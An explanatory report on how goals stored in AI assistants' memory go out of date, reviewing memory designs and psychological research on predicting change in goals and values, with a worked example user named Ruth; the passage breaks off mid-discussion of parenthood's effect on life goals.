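# Outdated User Goals in AI Assistant Memory

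## What a stored goal is and how it goes out of date

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep information about their users from one conversation to the next. This feature is called memory, and ChatGPT has had it since April 2024. A memory can hold facts about the user, such as a name, job or home town, and things the user wants, such as to finish a thesis or get out of debt. A stored goal is a record in memory of something the user wants to achieve or maintain. Some stored goals, such as finishing a thesis, usually have a deadline. A stored goal with no end date of its own, such as eating less meat, is a standing goal.

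People's goals change, but the stored record of a goal stays the same unless the user or some process in the assistant rewrites it. An assistant can therefore spend months helping a person towards something she has given up. The severity of this problem depends on how fast goals change, whether people anticipate the change, and how the memory works.

### How goals get into memory

Users enter some stored goals directly. ChatGPT has a settings field, custom instructions, where the user can write up to 1,500 characters about herself and the replies she wants. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the text applies immediately to every chat. It stays in force until she changes or removes it. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends using the field for stable preferences such as role, tone and format.

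Users can also ask an assistant to save a single item. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the examples "Always give me vegetarian recipes", which is an instruction, and "Remember that I don't own a car", which is a fact. Both go in the same list. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*.

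Assistants draw the rest from conversations without being asked. Claude now saves separate topics during a chat, while an older version rewrote a summary of the user every 24 hours (Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). ChatGPT has drawn on past chats since April 2025 through what OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes as a background process, which the company redesigned in 2026. Background synthesis is the general term for a process that rewrites an assistant's memory of a user between conversations.

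Most memory entries seem to be saved without a request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries donated by ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European privacy law. A search for words like "remember", "store" or "save" found requests in only 84 of the messages behind these entries, about 4%. The search would miss requests worded differently, so the true share is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most entries to have been requested. Of the participants who had any entries, 97% had at least one recording a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals. A person who never asked ChatGPT to keep a goal may therefore have several stored, and she is unlikely to retract them if she doesn't know they exist.

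### One entry, from writing to reply

Ruth is an invented user whose assistant stores three entries about her in January: she wants to run a marathon in October, she wants to be promoted to manager, and she avoids peanuts because of an allergy. In June she has a child.

The marathon entry goes through a cycle that researchers describe in slightly different words. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide it into formation, evolution and retrieval. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, speaks of a loop of writing, managing and reading, and gives two equations for it. With the symbols turned into words, they are:

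> reply = model(message, entries retrieved for that message, active goals)
>
> new memory = update(old memory, message, reply, feedback)

Ruth tells an AI assistant that she is running her first marathon in October and asks for a training plan. A language model reads the exchange and decides what to save to memory. For example, *MemBubble* (2026), a research benchmark, instructs the model to leave out passing moods and one-off requests and to keep "stable personal background", which includes long-term goals, occupation and education. Under those rules, the model drops the request for a plan and keeps something like "User is training for a marathon in October". Dash and colleagues also class desires as durable, in contrast to emotions. A goal is durable compared with a mood, but not compared with an allergy.

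At the storage stage, the system saves the sentence, often with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences about similar things have embeddings that are close together. A well-designed system also maintains its stored memories at this stage, and Du lists merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting as ways to do so. If nothing triggers this maintenance, the sentence stays as it was saved.

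*Retrieval.* In March Ruth asks what to eat for breakfast. The system compares her question with the stored entries and fetches the closest matches. Closeness of meaning has nothing to do with whether an entry still holds. (Some designs skip the search and give the model a whole summary at the start of each conversation, which has the same weakness.)

*Use.* The system gives the model the fetched text along with Ruth's question, and the model recommends porridge before long runs. ChatGPT may list its sources under a reply like this, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the list may not include every factor that shaped the reply.

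Du's first equation has a separate slot for active goals, but what Ruth said in January enters as text among the retrieved entries, and the model has to determine whether it still describes a goal. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that tries to keep active goals separate from retrieved text. It stores pending intentions in their own list, marks each as "once" or "recurring", and does not treat an old record found in a search as a pending intention.

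### Stale, wrong and irrelevant entries

A stale entry is a stored goal that was true when the assistant wrote it but no longer describes what the user wants. Two other faults, mistaken inference and irrelevance, produce similar bad replies. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists examples of all three among the known limitations of a Gemini feature that draws on a user's email, photos and other data. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. It might recommend heavy metal concerts because of a receipt for tickets that were a present for the user's brother. It might also answer a general question about socks by recommending running socks because the user has a marathon coming up.

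Some entries were never true, because the assistant read too much into what the user said. A ChatGPT user in the data of Dash and colleagues asked for bands like Nirvana, and the assistant stored "User likes Nirvana." In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) recalls running a pretend stock portfolio with an AI assistant for fun. About six months later, while he was planning real investments, the assistant told him how much one of his pretend holdings had gained. Such entries seem to be a minority. Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each entry followed from what the user had said, and it rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of these entries were rated low because they were based on uploaded files that the rating model could not access.

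That check doesn't detect staleness, though, because it compares an entry only with what the user had said by the time it was written. "User is training for a marathon in October" would get a perfect score in January and would still get one in December, after the race.

Whether a stored entry is relevant depends on the request as well as the entry. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a liking for Sichuan food, which is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may or may not matter when the user orders dinner. It treats vegetarianism as always relevant to ordering dinner. Current systems handle this badly. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with several memory systems and found that scores for avoiding needless personalisation, flattery and repetition were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. Some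 drop was inevitable, because a model without memory has no stored entries to bring up. But the memory systems also retrieved entries when none were relevant to the question.

The three faults arise at different points in the cycle, so it helps to distinguish them. A better check at the time of writing would catch the entry about the brother's concert tickets, and better retrieval would deal with the one about socks. Neither would catch the anniversary dinner entry, which was accurate when written and relevant to a question about dinner plans, but became outdated while it was stored.

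### How a goal stops holding

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) built a formal theory around the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their agent was dealing with its own goals, whereas an assistant stores a user's goals and can't observe most of those conditions.

Psychologists often treat commitment to a goal as the product of two factors. In Noba's teaching text *Motives and Goals*, these are the goal's value and the person's expectation of reaching it. If either falls to zero, so does commitment. This explains two of the ways a goal goes out of date: the person stops valuing it, or stops expecting to reach it.

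| What happens to the goal | Example | Can a calendar detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its date passes | A user is planning a party for next Saturday, and Sunday comes | Yes |
| The user achieves it | A learner driver passes her test | Only that the test date has gone by |
| The user abandons it | A user gives up learning Welsh | No |
| Another goal replaces it | A user saving for a car decides to save for a flat | No |
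| It loses importance | A user who meant to read fifty books a year stops counting, without ever deciding to | No |
| Circumstances put it out of reach | A user who cycles to work breaks her leg | No |

The party is OpenAI's own example of what memory should get right. The redesigned memory lets ChatGPT change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the month is over. This is useful, but it assumes that the user took the trip just because the date has passed. Venkatachary lists this mistake among Gemini's, describing a booking that was treated as a completed action even though the user had cancelled it.

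*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for out-of-date memories, includes a user who tells an assistant that she cycles to work every day. Months later, she mentions that she broke her leg playing basketball, but says nothing about cycling. A system that searches by similarity may still retrieve the cycling entry when she next asks about her commute. The entry can also become accurate again once her leg heals.

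A standing goal has no end date, so an assistant cannot use the calendar to tell when it has expired. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) separates achievement goals, which an agent discards once it has achieved them, from maintenance goals, which it keeps pursuing after the first success, as a thermostat maintains a temperature. Eating less meat is a maintenance goal, so success does not end it. It ends when the user stops caring about it, and people seldom tell their software when that happens.

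### Three things that may be predictable

A change of goals can be predictable in three ways: we may know that it will happen, when it will happen, or in which direction. We can know one of these without knowing the others. Ruth will very likely have dropped some of her present goals in ten years, even if we can't tell which ones or what will replace them. The marathon goal ends on a date fixed well in advance, but some runners then enter another race and others stop running. For a doctoral student, the direction is fairly clear, since sooner or later she will want a job more than a thesis, but it is hard to predict when.

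Ruth's child was born in June, so in January she already knew roughly when her life would change, and she may have planned the October race as her return to running. She could not be sure how she would feel about the promotion after the birth. She might want it more for the salary, or less because of the hours. Her assistant had even less information, because none of its three entries mentioned a pregnancy.

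If an assistant has grounds to think only that a user's goal is likely to change, it has a reason to trust an old entry less. If it also knows when the change is likely, it can choose a good time to check. Only knowing how the goal will change would let it start serving the new goal without asking, and that is the hardest of the three to learn.

### Ruth's entries in December

By December the marathon entry is no longer useful as a goal. The assistant cannot tell whether Ruth ran the race unless she mentions it. The entry is still slightly useful as history, because a person who once planned to run a marathon probably likes running.

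The promotion entry is harder to judge. It reads as it did in January and has no date. Ruth may have got the job, lost interest, put the idea off until the child is older, or become keener. If she has been on leave, she may have done nothing about it for months, but *Resisting, recognizing, and returning* points out that people pause and resume their goals many times, and that failing to act on a goal is different from giving it up. The entry is still evidence of what she wants. How much weaker that evidence has become since January depends on how long such ambitions usually last, which researchers can measure.

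The peanut entry is still as valid as when Ruth gave it. It is worded like a goal because it is about avoiding something, but it is a medical fact, and having a child did not change it.

Real memory stores mix the two in the same way. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) audited 7,051 ChatGPT memory logs from 766 users and counted health disclosures in 41% of them. That figure is high because most of what it counts is social and demographic detail that bears on health only indirectly. Under the narrower legal definition that Dash and colleagues used, the share in their own sample is about 4% of entries. Desires appear in about 38%. Claude is an exception because it does not store health topics by default, so it would have no peanut entry unless the user had turned that setting on.

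Some mistakes also do much more harm than others. An out-of-date training plan wastes a few minutes of Ruth's time, but a missed allergy record could threaten a life, as Du notes of medical assistants. A rule that lowered the assistant's confidence in every entry a little each month would therefore do the most harm when applied to the peanut allergy, even though that entry's age is no reason to doubt it.

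## Whether people foresee changes in what they want

Assistants could avoid many stale entries if users could say, when they state a goal, how long they will want it. Ruth might have told her assistant in January that she wanted to be a manager but would probably care less by the summer, and the assistant could have stored both the goal and the prediction. This only works if people foresee such changes. Psychologists have studied whether they do, mostly by asking about personality, values and tastes. Their best-known finding is the end-of-history illusion, a reported tendency for people to believe that they have changed a lot in the past but will change little in the future.

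### Comparing predictions with recollections

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some to predict how they would change in the next ten years and others to recall how they had changed in the last ten. They then compared the predictions of people at one age with the recollections of people ten years older, rather than following the same people over time. For example, they compared the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds, because both concern the decade between 30 and 40. If people foresaw and remembered change accurately, the predicted and recalled amounts of change should be about equal.

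In the personality study, participants filled in a ten-item questionnaire covering five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They then filled it in again, either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers averaged the absolute difference between the two sets of answers over the five traits. They did the same with ratings of the importance of ten values, including success, security and hedonism. For preferences, participants named their favourite kind of music, holiday, food and hobby, and their best friend. They then said whether each had been the same ten years ago, or would be the same in ten years.

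| What people rated | Participants | Standardised effect | Rough size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| Values | 2,717 | −0.46 | 1.0 standard deviations |
| Preferences | 7,130 | −0.19 | 0.4 standard deviations |

The effects are negative because people predicted less change than people ten years older recalled. (The last column converts them on the assumption that the two groups were equally large.) The gap for personality was about the same at every age. The gap for values and preferences was wider among younger people, but the oldest participants showed it too. The large gap for values matters most here because values are closer to goals than traits are. For example, someone who stops caring about success has less reason to want to be a manager.

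Participants in all but a small final study came through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% were women. Quoidbach and colleagues found the gap in men and women separately, but people who visit a site about happiness may be unusually inclined to think they have changed.

In the final study, 170 adults said how much they would pay to see a band in concert. Some named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it in ten years' time. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered an average of $129, 61% more than the second group's $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes.

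This study is weaker than it looks. *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) points out that people looking back know things about their old favourite band that people looking ahead cannot know about their current one. Those looking back may have disliked the band's later albums, or already seen it play many times. The prices were also hypothetical.

Quoidbach and colleagues offered two explanations for the illusion but could not tell from their data which was right. People may like who they are and prefer not to think about becoming someone else, or they may find future changes hard to imagine and mistake that difficulty for a sign that the changes are unlikely. The second explanation would fit goals well. In January Ruth could easily picture herself as a manager, but she would have found it harder to picture herself not caring about the job.

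### Recollection as a measure of change

The gap between predictions and recollections could arise because people predict too little change or because they remember more change than there was.

Quoidbach and colleagues answered this objection with data from a separate survey, Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), which had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. MIDUS used a different questionnaire, so they could not compare its scores directly with their own. Instead they compared intraclass correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores are identical and fall as the scores diverge. The correlation was 0.52 between the two MIDUS measurements, 0.51 between present and recalled personality in their own sample, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. By this measure, people remembered about as much change as really happens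 and predicted too little.

The match between 0.51 and 0.52 is weaker evidence that people remember their past personalities accurately than it seems. The two samples answered different questionnaires and came from different populations. People's answers to a questionnaire also vary a little from one occasion to the next even when their personality stays the same, and in MIDUS that variation counts as change. The people recalling their past gave both sets of answers in one sitting, with the first set fresh in their minds, so accurate recollections should have looked more stable than the MIDUS scores. They looked equally unstable, which may mean that people exaggerated how much they had changed.

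Later waves of the same survey allow a direct check of people's memory of their life satisfaction, though not of their personality. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used the answers of 2,390 adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions, about nine years apart. On the second occasion, they rated their present lives 7.98 on average and recalled their lives ten years earlier as 7.45, but the ratings they had actually given nine years before averaged 7.91. On average, they remembered an improvement of about half a point when their ratings had barely changed.

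Quoidbach and colleagues included the preference study partly to get round the problem of memory, because people are unlikely to forget who their best friend was. That argument is fair for best friends but less convincing for vaguer preferences. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (2023), Driebe, Stern and colleagues traced 204 people who had described their ideal partner in 2006. About 13 years later, these people described their ideal partner again and said how they thought their preferences had changed. The changes they perceived correlated with the changes in their ratings at only 0.20 on average, where 1 would be perfect insight and 0 would be none.

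### Expecting change without knowing its direction

A person may be sure that she will change without knowing which way. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg argued that Quoidbach and colleagues had overlooked this, and called the oversight "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a psychological statistics blog, explains his point with an example.

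Suppose your extraversion score is 50 out of 100, and you expect it to move by about 15 points over the next ten years but have no idea whether it will rise or fall. Your best guess for your score in ten years is 50, halfway between 35 and 65. The researcher subtracts your current score from that guess and records that you predicted no change, even though you expected to move by about 15 points. Someone looking back knows which way her score moved, so if it rose or fell by 15 points, the researcher records a change of 15.

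The two groups were therefore giving answers to different questions:

> from people predicting: the size of (average expected future score − present score)
>
> from people recalling: the average size of (present score − past score)

If people know exactly how much they tend to change, the first quantity can never be larger than the second, and the two are equal only when all the possible changes are in the same direction. People who knew how much they would change, but not in which direction, would seem to have a large end-of-history illusion even though they had made no mistake.

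A similar problem affects the preference study. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 30% chance that each of her five favourites will be different in ten years. "The same" is then her best answer for all five, so she scores zero for predicted change, even though she expects one or two to change. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which left some room for doubt, but Quoidbach and colleagues reduced it to two categories for clarity. Their supplement reports an effect of −0.06 on the original scale, about a third of the published −0.19. The illusion was smaller when the analysis kept participants' uncertainty, as one would expect if Ellenberg's objection is right.

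Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. In a follow-up, they asked 1,163 people either how much they had "changed as a person" in the last ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. The question ignores the direction of change, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out, and people still predicted less change than others recalled. This result is the paper's best evidence that the illusion is real. But it still relies on memory, and some participants may have imagined one likely future self and judged how different she seemed, which would let increases and decreases cancel out again. The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the paper gives an unstandardised coefficient of −0.74 without stating the range of the rating scale.

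*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* finds Ellenberg's criticism valid and reports that the illusion largely disappeared when commenters on his blog reanalysed the datasets that allowed it. It concludes that an effect probably exists but is much smaller and more fragile than the 2013 paper suggested. That seems right for personality. Nobody has asked the directionless version of the question about values, so Ellenberg's objection leaves the gap for values, the largest of the three, most in doubt.

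### Studies that followed the same people

To test whether people foresee changes in themselves, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, surveyed two groups of young adults twice. The first group was 155 American college students, surveyed in December 2013 and December 2014, and the second was 203 students about to graduate, surveyed in May and September 2016. Both times, participants rated their personality and values, and the second group also answered ten factual quiz questions. In the first survey, participants predicted their later answers, and in the second they recalled their earlier ones.

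When increases and decreases are counted alike, people predicted less change than occurred, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations across the measures. They also recalled less change than had occurred, by 0.51. The difference between predicted and recalled change, the only one Quoidbach and colleagues had measured, was 0.18. If these figures are right, the original design missed most of the error, because people underestimate both past and future change.

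They probably overstate the error, however. Participants again gave a single predicted score for each item, so Ellenberg's objection applies to the 0.72. It can't explain the 0.51, since people looking back can know which way they changed. Chance variation in the answers might explain it, because any variation counts as change when direction is ignored. The one exception that Molouki and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation. The pattern did not hold for a ten-item personality questionnaire, which was the more stable of their two personality measures. When another group took both questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, scores correlated at 0.92 on the ten-item version and 0.80 on the five-item version.

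The results that keep track of direction are more robust, because random ups and downs cancel out in an average. Molouki and colleagues treated an increase in a trait or value as an improvement, having checked that most people see it that way. On the five-item personality measure in the year-long study, about half the students improved and half declined:

| Group | Average change predicted | Average change measured |
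|---|---|---|
| Students who improved | +7.7 | +13.1 |
| Students who declined | +3.6 | −12.3 |

Overall, the students predicted a rise of about 5.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the actual rise was about 0.3. Molouki and colleagues concluded that people neglect the possibility of decline in particular. Some of the contrast between the two rows is to be expected, because if nearly everyone predicts a modest improvement, the predictions of those who get worse will be less accurate than those of people who get better. But the general optimism is real and appeared on average across all the measures. The students also showed a little foresight, since those who improved had predicted more improvement than the others.

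This optimism may matter more for goals than the end-of-history illusion. Many stored goals are plans for self-improvement, such as getting fit or drinking less, and someone who expects to become more disciplined will expect to stick to them. These students tended not to predict outcomes like giving up.

Harris and Busseri's results give less support to the illusion. They compared the change in life satisfaction that people expected over the next ten years with the change nine years later. They found that 37.7% were accurate about the amount of change, 35.9% had expected too little and 26.4% had expected too much. Harris and Busseri stress that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, which is contrary to the illusion. But 73.6% were either accurate or expected too little, and expecting too little was the more common mistake. Most people who expected too little had predicted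 no change at all, which is also a sensible prediction for someone who thinks her life is as likely to get worse as better.

Younger and middle-aged adults tended to expect more satisfaction than they later reported, and adults over 60 tended to expect less. Average satisfaction hardly changed across the three occasions (7.91, 7.98 and 7.94). Younger adults were also the least likely to expect too little change (31.8%, against 38.7% of the oldest group), whereas Quoidbach and colleagues had found that the illusion for values and preferences was strongest in the young.

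People may simply expect life satisfaction to vary. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 American adults how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought personality traits changed less than nearly everything else on the list, which included health, income and how often people socialise. Wright and colleagues then measured average changes in eight long-running surveys with a total of 166,971 participants. Personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more.

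The participants in that study judged people in general, so it does not show that people misjudge their own futures. It does suggest why they might predict too little change in their personalities and too much in their satisfaction with life. The study did not cover goals. People surely know that goals end, since many are meant to be finished, but they may think of a standing goal such as eating less meat as part of who they are, and so treat it more like a trait.

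Nationality matters too. In samples of 815 Americans and 794 Japanese adults who rated their personalities in the present, ten years ago and ten years ahead, the gap between recalled and predicted change was about three times as wide among the Americans. Yet the Americans predicted more change than the Japanese did:

| Average change per item | Recalled | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
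| Japan | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The gap was wider among the Americans because they recalled much more change. They also rated their past selves as worse than their present selves, which the Japanese on average did not. Americans with higher self-esteem had wider gaps. So a wide gap can come from a low opinion of one's past self as well as from a failure to imagine the future, and an assistant's designers could not use the gap to identify the users who are worst at foreseeing change.

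### Projection bias

Economists describe a related error that avoids several of these difficulties. Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. According to Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), people usually understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In its simplest form, with utility (how much a person gets out of something) put as "liking", their formula is:

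> predicted liking = (1 − α) × true future liking + α × present liking

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. When α is 0, a person predicts her future tastes perfectly, and when it is 1, she expects them to stay as they are.

Suppose Ruth's wish to be a manager is 8 out of 10 in January and will be 3 once the baby is born, and her α is 0.4. She will predict 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8, which is 5. She correctly expects to want the job less, but she thinks she will still be fairly interested when she will be close to giving up on it. If she tells her assistant in January that she'll still want the promotion in the autumn, that will be her honest prediction.

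Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate the bias with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), who asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Some chose when they were hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times of day.

| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
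| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

If 78% and 26% represent what people really want when hungry and when full, the figure for hungry workers choosing for a time after lunch should have been 26%, but it was 42%. The figure for full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon should have been 78%, but it was 56%. Treating these percentages as if they measured liking gives an α of about 0.3 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply here, because everyone knows that lunch reduces hunger. The workers had also experienced the change before, since they had been hungry thousands of times.

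The evidence extends to slower changes. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life in a year's time, with and without the operation. A year later, those who had received a kidney were less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those who had not were happier. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that both groups failed to foresee how far they would get used to their situation. Projection bias can thus lead people to expect too *much* change in their happiness, because they expect too little change in the tastes and standards by which they judge their lives. (They mention one possible exception to the rule that people get the direction right: people expect to get used to noise, but it tends to irritate them more over time.)

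People show the end-of-history illusion when they admit to having changed but do not expect to change again. Projection bias, by contrast, involves no claim about the past. A man who believes that he has always been the same and always will be does not show the illusion, but he has a strong projection bias if his tastes then change. Projection bias can also operate between lunch and late afternoon, while researchers have mostly looked for the illusion over a decade.

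For assistant memory, projection bias is the more useful idea, because it concerns a particular want in particular circumstances. It also suggests why memory might fill up with goals that users hold only weakly. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people whose enjoyment of a product varies from day to day will overvalue it on good days. If they have many chances to buy it and cannot easily return it, they will buy too often. Stating a goal to an assistant is similar. A user is most likely to say she is going to learn Welsh on a day when she feels keen. The assistant can store the goal on any such day, and she may never think to retract it on days when she feels less keen.

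### What "always" is worth

Users sometimes state a goal as if it were permanent, as in Google's example, "Always give me vegetarian recipes". "Always" here probably means "every time I ask for a recipe", not "for the rest of my life", so the user may not be predicting anything. Even if it is meant as a prediction, it is weak evidence that the goal will last. It would be strong evidence only if people who keep their goals said "always" much more often than people who drop them. Projection bias is a reason to doubt this, because enthusiastic users tend to expect to stay enthusiastic whether or not they do.

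People's predictions about how they will change are weak but useful evidence. The students who improved had predicted more improvement than those who declined, and the hungry office workers adjusted their orders for a time when they would be full. A user who says that a goal is only for this year probably knows something her assistant does not, so the assistant should store that time limit with the goal.

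These findings don't establish how quickly an assistant should doubt an old entry. Even a perfect measurement of the end-of-history illusion would show only that people expect too little change, not what share of users still want to learn Welsh after six months. The main studies also didn't measure specific personal goals. They asked about traits, values, favourite foods and satisfaction with life, and a person can drop the goal of running a marathon without any of these changing. A separate dataset that tracked people's preferences for 13 weeks and includes their own forecasts would allow a more direct test.

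Ellenberg's objection is useful to anyone designing an assistant that asks users how long a goal will last. If a user thinks there is a 60% chance that she will still want a promotion in a year, she can honestly answer "yes" when the assistant asks whether she will. The assistant would then store the "yes" but not the 40% chance that she won't. It would learn more by asking how likely she is to change her mind by then.

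## How fast goals change and what life events do to them

When an assistant finds an old goal in its memory, it needs to know the goal's persistence probability, which is the probability that the user still holds it. Researchers have rarely measured this directly. Psychologists usually ask people how important various goals are to them and ask again months or years later. They summarise the answers in two ways, and neither converts easily into a persistence probability.

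### Keeping one's place while caring less

Rank-order stability is how consistently people keep their position relative to one another over time. Psychologists express it as a correlation, which is 1 when everyone keeps the same relative position and about 0 when earlier ratings don't predict later ones. Mean-level change is the rise or fall of the group's average. *Personality Development*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, shows the difference with three children whose agreeableness scores all rise by 20 points as they grow up, so the correlation is 1 even though every child has changed.

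Goals can move in the opposite direction. Suppose four people rate the importance of a successful career from 0 to 10 at age 20 and again at age 40. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Person | At 20 | At 40, if everyone cares less | At 40, if people swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation with ratings at 20 | | 1 | −1 |

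Suppose also that people pursue a career goal only while they rate it 6 or higher. Ana and Ben pursue it at 20. If everyone comes to care less, only Ana still pursues it at 40, so half of those who pursued it at 20 have given up, even though the correlation is perfect. If people swap places, the average stays at 6, but Ana and Ben have both given up the goal and Carla and Dev have started pursuing it. In either case, an assistant that stored Ben's goal when he was 20 would have an outdated memory.

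Correlations are hard to picture, but there is a way to convert them. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of r implies that, of the people who were in the top half of the group at first,

> share still in the top half later = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If the correlation between old and new ratings is 0, someone in the top half on the old rating has a 50% chance of being in the top half on the new one, the same as chance. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 67%, and at 0.9 it is 86%. These percentages are still not the probability that someone keeps a goal, because being in the top half of a group is different from holding a goal, but they show how well an old rating predicts a new one.

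### Life goals from 18 to 40

Much of the evidence on life goals comes from one group of students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992. *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood* (Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins, 2004) analysed data from 298 of them, who rated their goals six times over four years. The correlations between ratings of the same goal one year apart were between 0.70 and 0.89. By the formula above, 75% to 85% of the students whose rating of a goal was in the top half of the group were still in the top half a year later. Most goals became less important on average, but the changes varied considerably from student to student.

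*Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* (Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up survey of these students about 20 years after they graduated. Of the original 508, 251 took part. They rated goals from 1 to 5, and the researchers grouped these goals into seven kinds.

| Kind of goal | Correlation, 18 to 22 | Correlation, 22 to 40 | Correlation, 18 to 40 | Change in average, 18 to 40 (standard deviations) |
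|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious (taking part in religious institutions) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| Family (marriage, children) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Aesthetic (being creative) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.38 |
| Political (influence in public affairs) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.40 |
| Social (helping people in need) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Hedonistic (fun and pleasure) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
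| Economic (career, wealth) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Average correlation | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | |

Over the 22 years, the average correlation of 0.49 means that about 66% of the people who began in the top half for a goal were still there at 40. Economic goals, like Ruth's wish to become a manager, were the least stable. Their correlation of 0.36 corresponds to 62%, only 12 points above the 50% expected by chance.

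The averages moved much less. Political goals fell furthest, by 0.40 standard deviations, which puts the average 40-year-old at the 34th percentile of 18-year-olds. Spread over 22 years, the falls range from 0.004 to 0.018 standard deviations a year. The news site Silicon Canals reports that the personality traits in Wright and colleagues' study moved by 0.017 to 0.026 a year, but that measure adds up rises and falls instead of letting them cancel. Averages alone would mislead a designer about how much life goals change, because many individuals were moving in different directions.

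Atherton and colleagues offer several reasons for the decline. People have limited time and energy, so they drop some goals as they get older. By 40, they may also have achieved some goals, such as getting married, or become too old for others. A goal's rating can therefore fall because the person has achieved it. A user who wanted to marry and has done so, for example, no longer needs help finding a partner.

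These figures also suggest that old goals don't fade at a constant rate. The average correlation was 0.63 over the four years of college. At that rate of decline, the correlation between ages 22 and 40 would have been about 0.12, but it was 0.55. Students seem to rearrange their priorities much faster than people in their thirties do.

Some people also seem to have moved away from their early goals in college and returned to them later. If goals at 18 affected goals at 40 only through goals at 22, the correlation between 18 and 40 would be about 0.35, the product of the correlations between 18 and 22 (0.63) and between 22 and 40 (0.55). It was 0.49, and it exceeded the product for all seven kinds of goal. An old memory entry can therefore contain information that a newer one lacks.

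Some features of the study probably make goals look more stable than they would in an assistant's memory. Atherton and colleagues corrected for measurement error, which raises the correlations. The original students all attended the same selective university, and about half of them did not take part at age 40. Roberts and colleagues studied the same students, so their results do not independently confirm the later findings of Atherton and colleagues.

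Lüdtke and colleagues surveyed 2,141 school leavers twice, two years apart. According to Atherton and colleagues, the correlations for life goals in that study were between 0.40 and 0.64, lower than the Berkeley students' over four years. Differences in the questionnaires or the treatment of measurement error may explain some of this. The goals, such as relationships, health, wealth and fame, were about as broad as the Berkeley students', but priorities may shift faster in people who have just left school. Personality traits had correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 in the same study, so the goals changed more than the traits did.

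### What parenthood and other events do

Ruth had a child after the date of her promotion entry but before her assistant might use it. *Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age* (Buchinger, 2023) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey, to study how parenthood affects goals. Its three studies cover 13 to 30 years. One traced nine goals, including career success, having children and self-fulfilment, and tested whether gender, parenthood, education, and growing up in East or West Germany affected how they developed. Of these factors, gender and parenthood mattered most.

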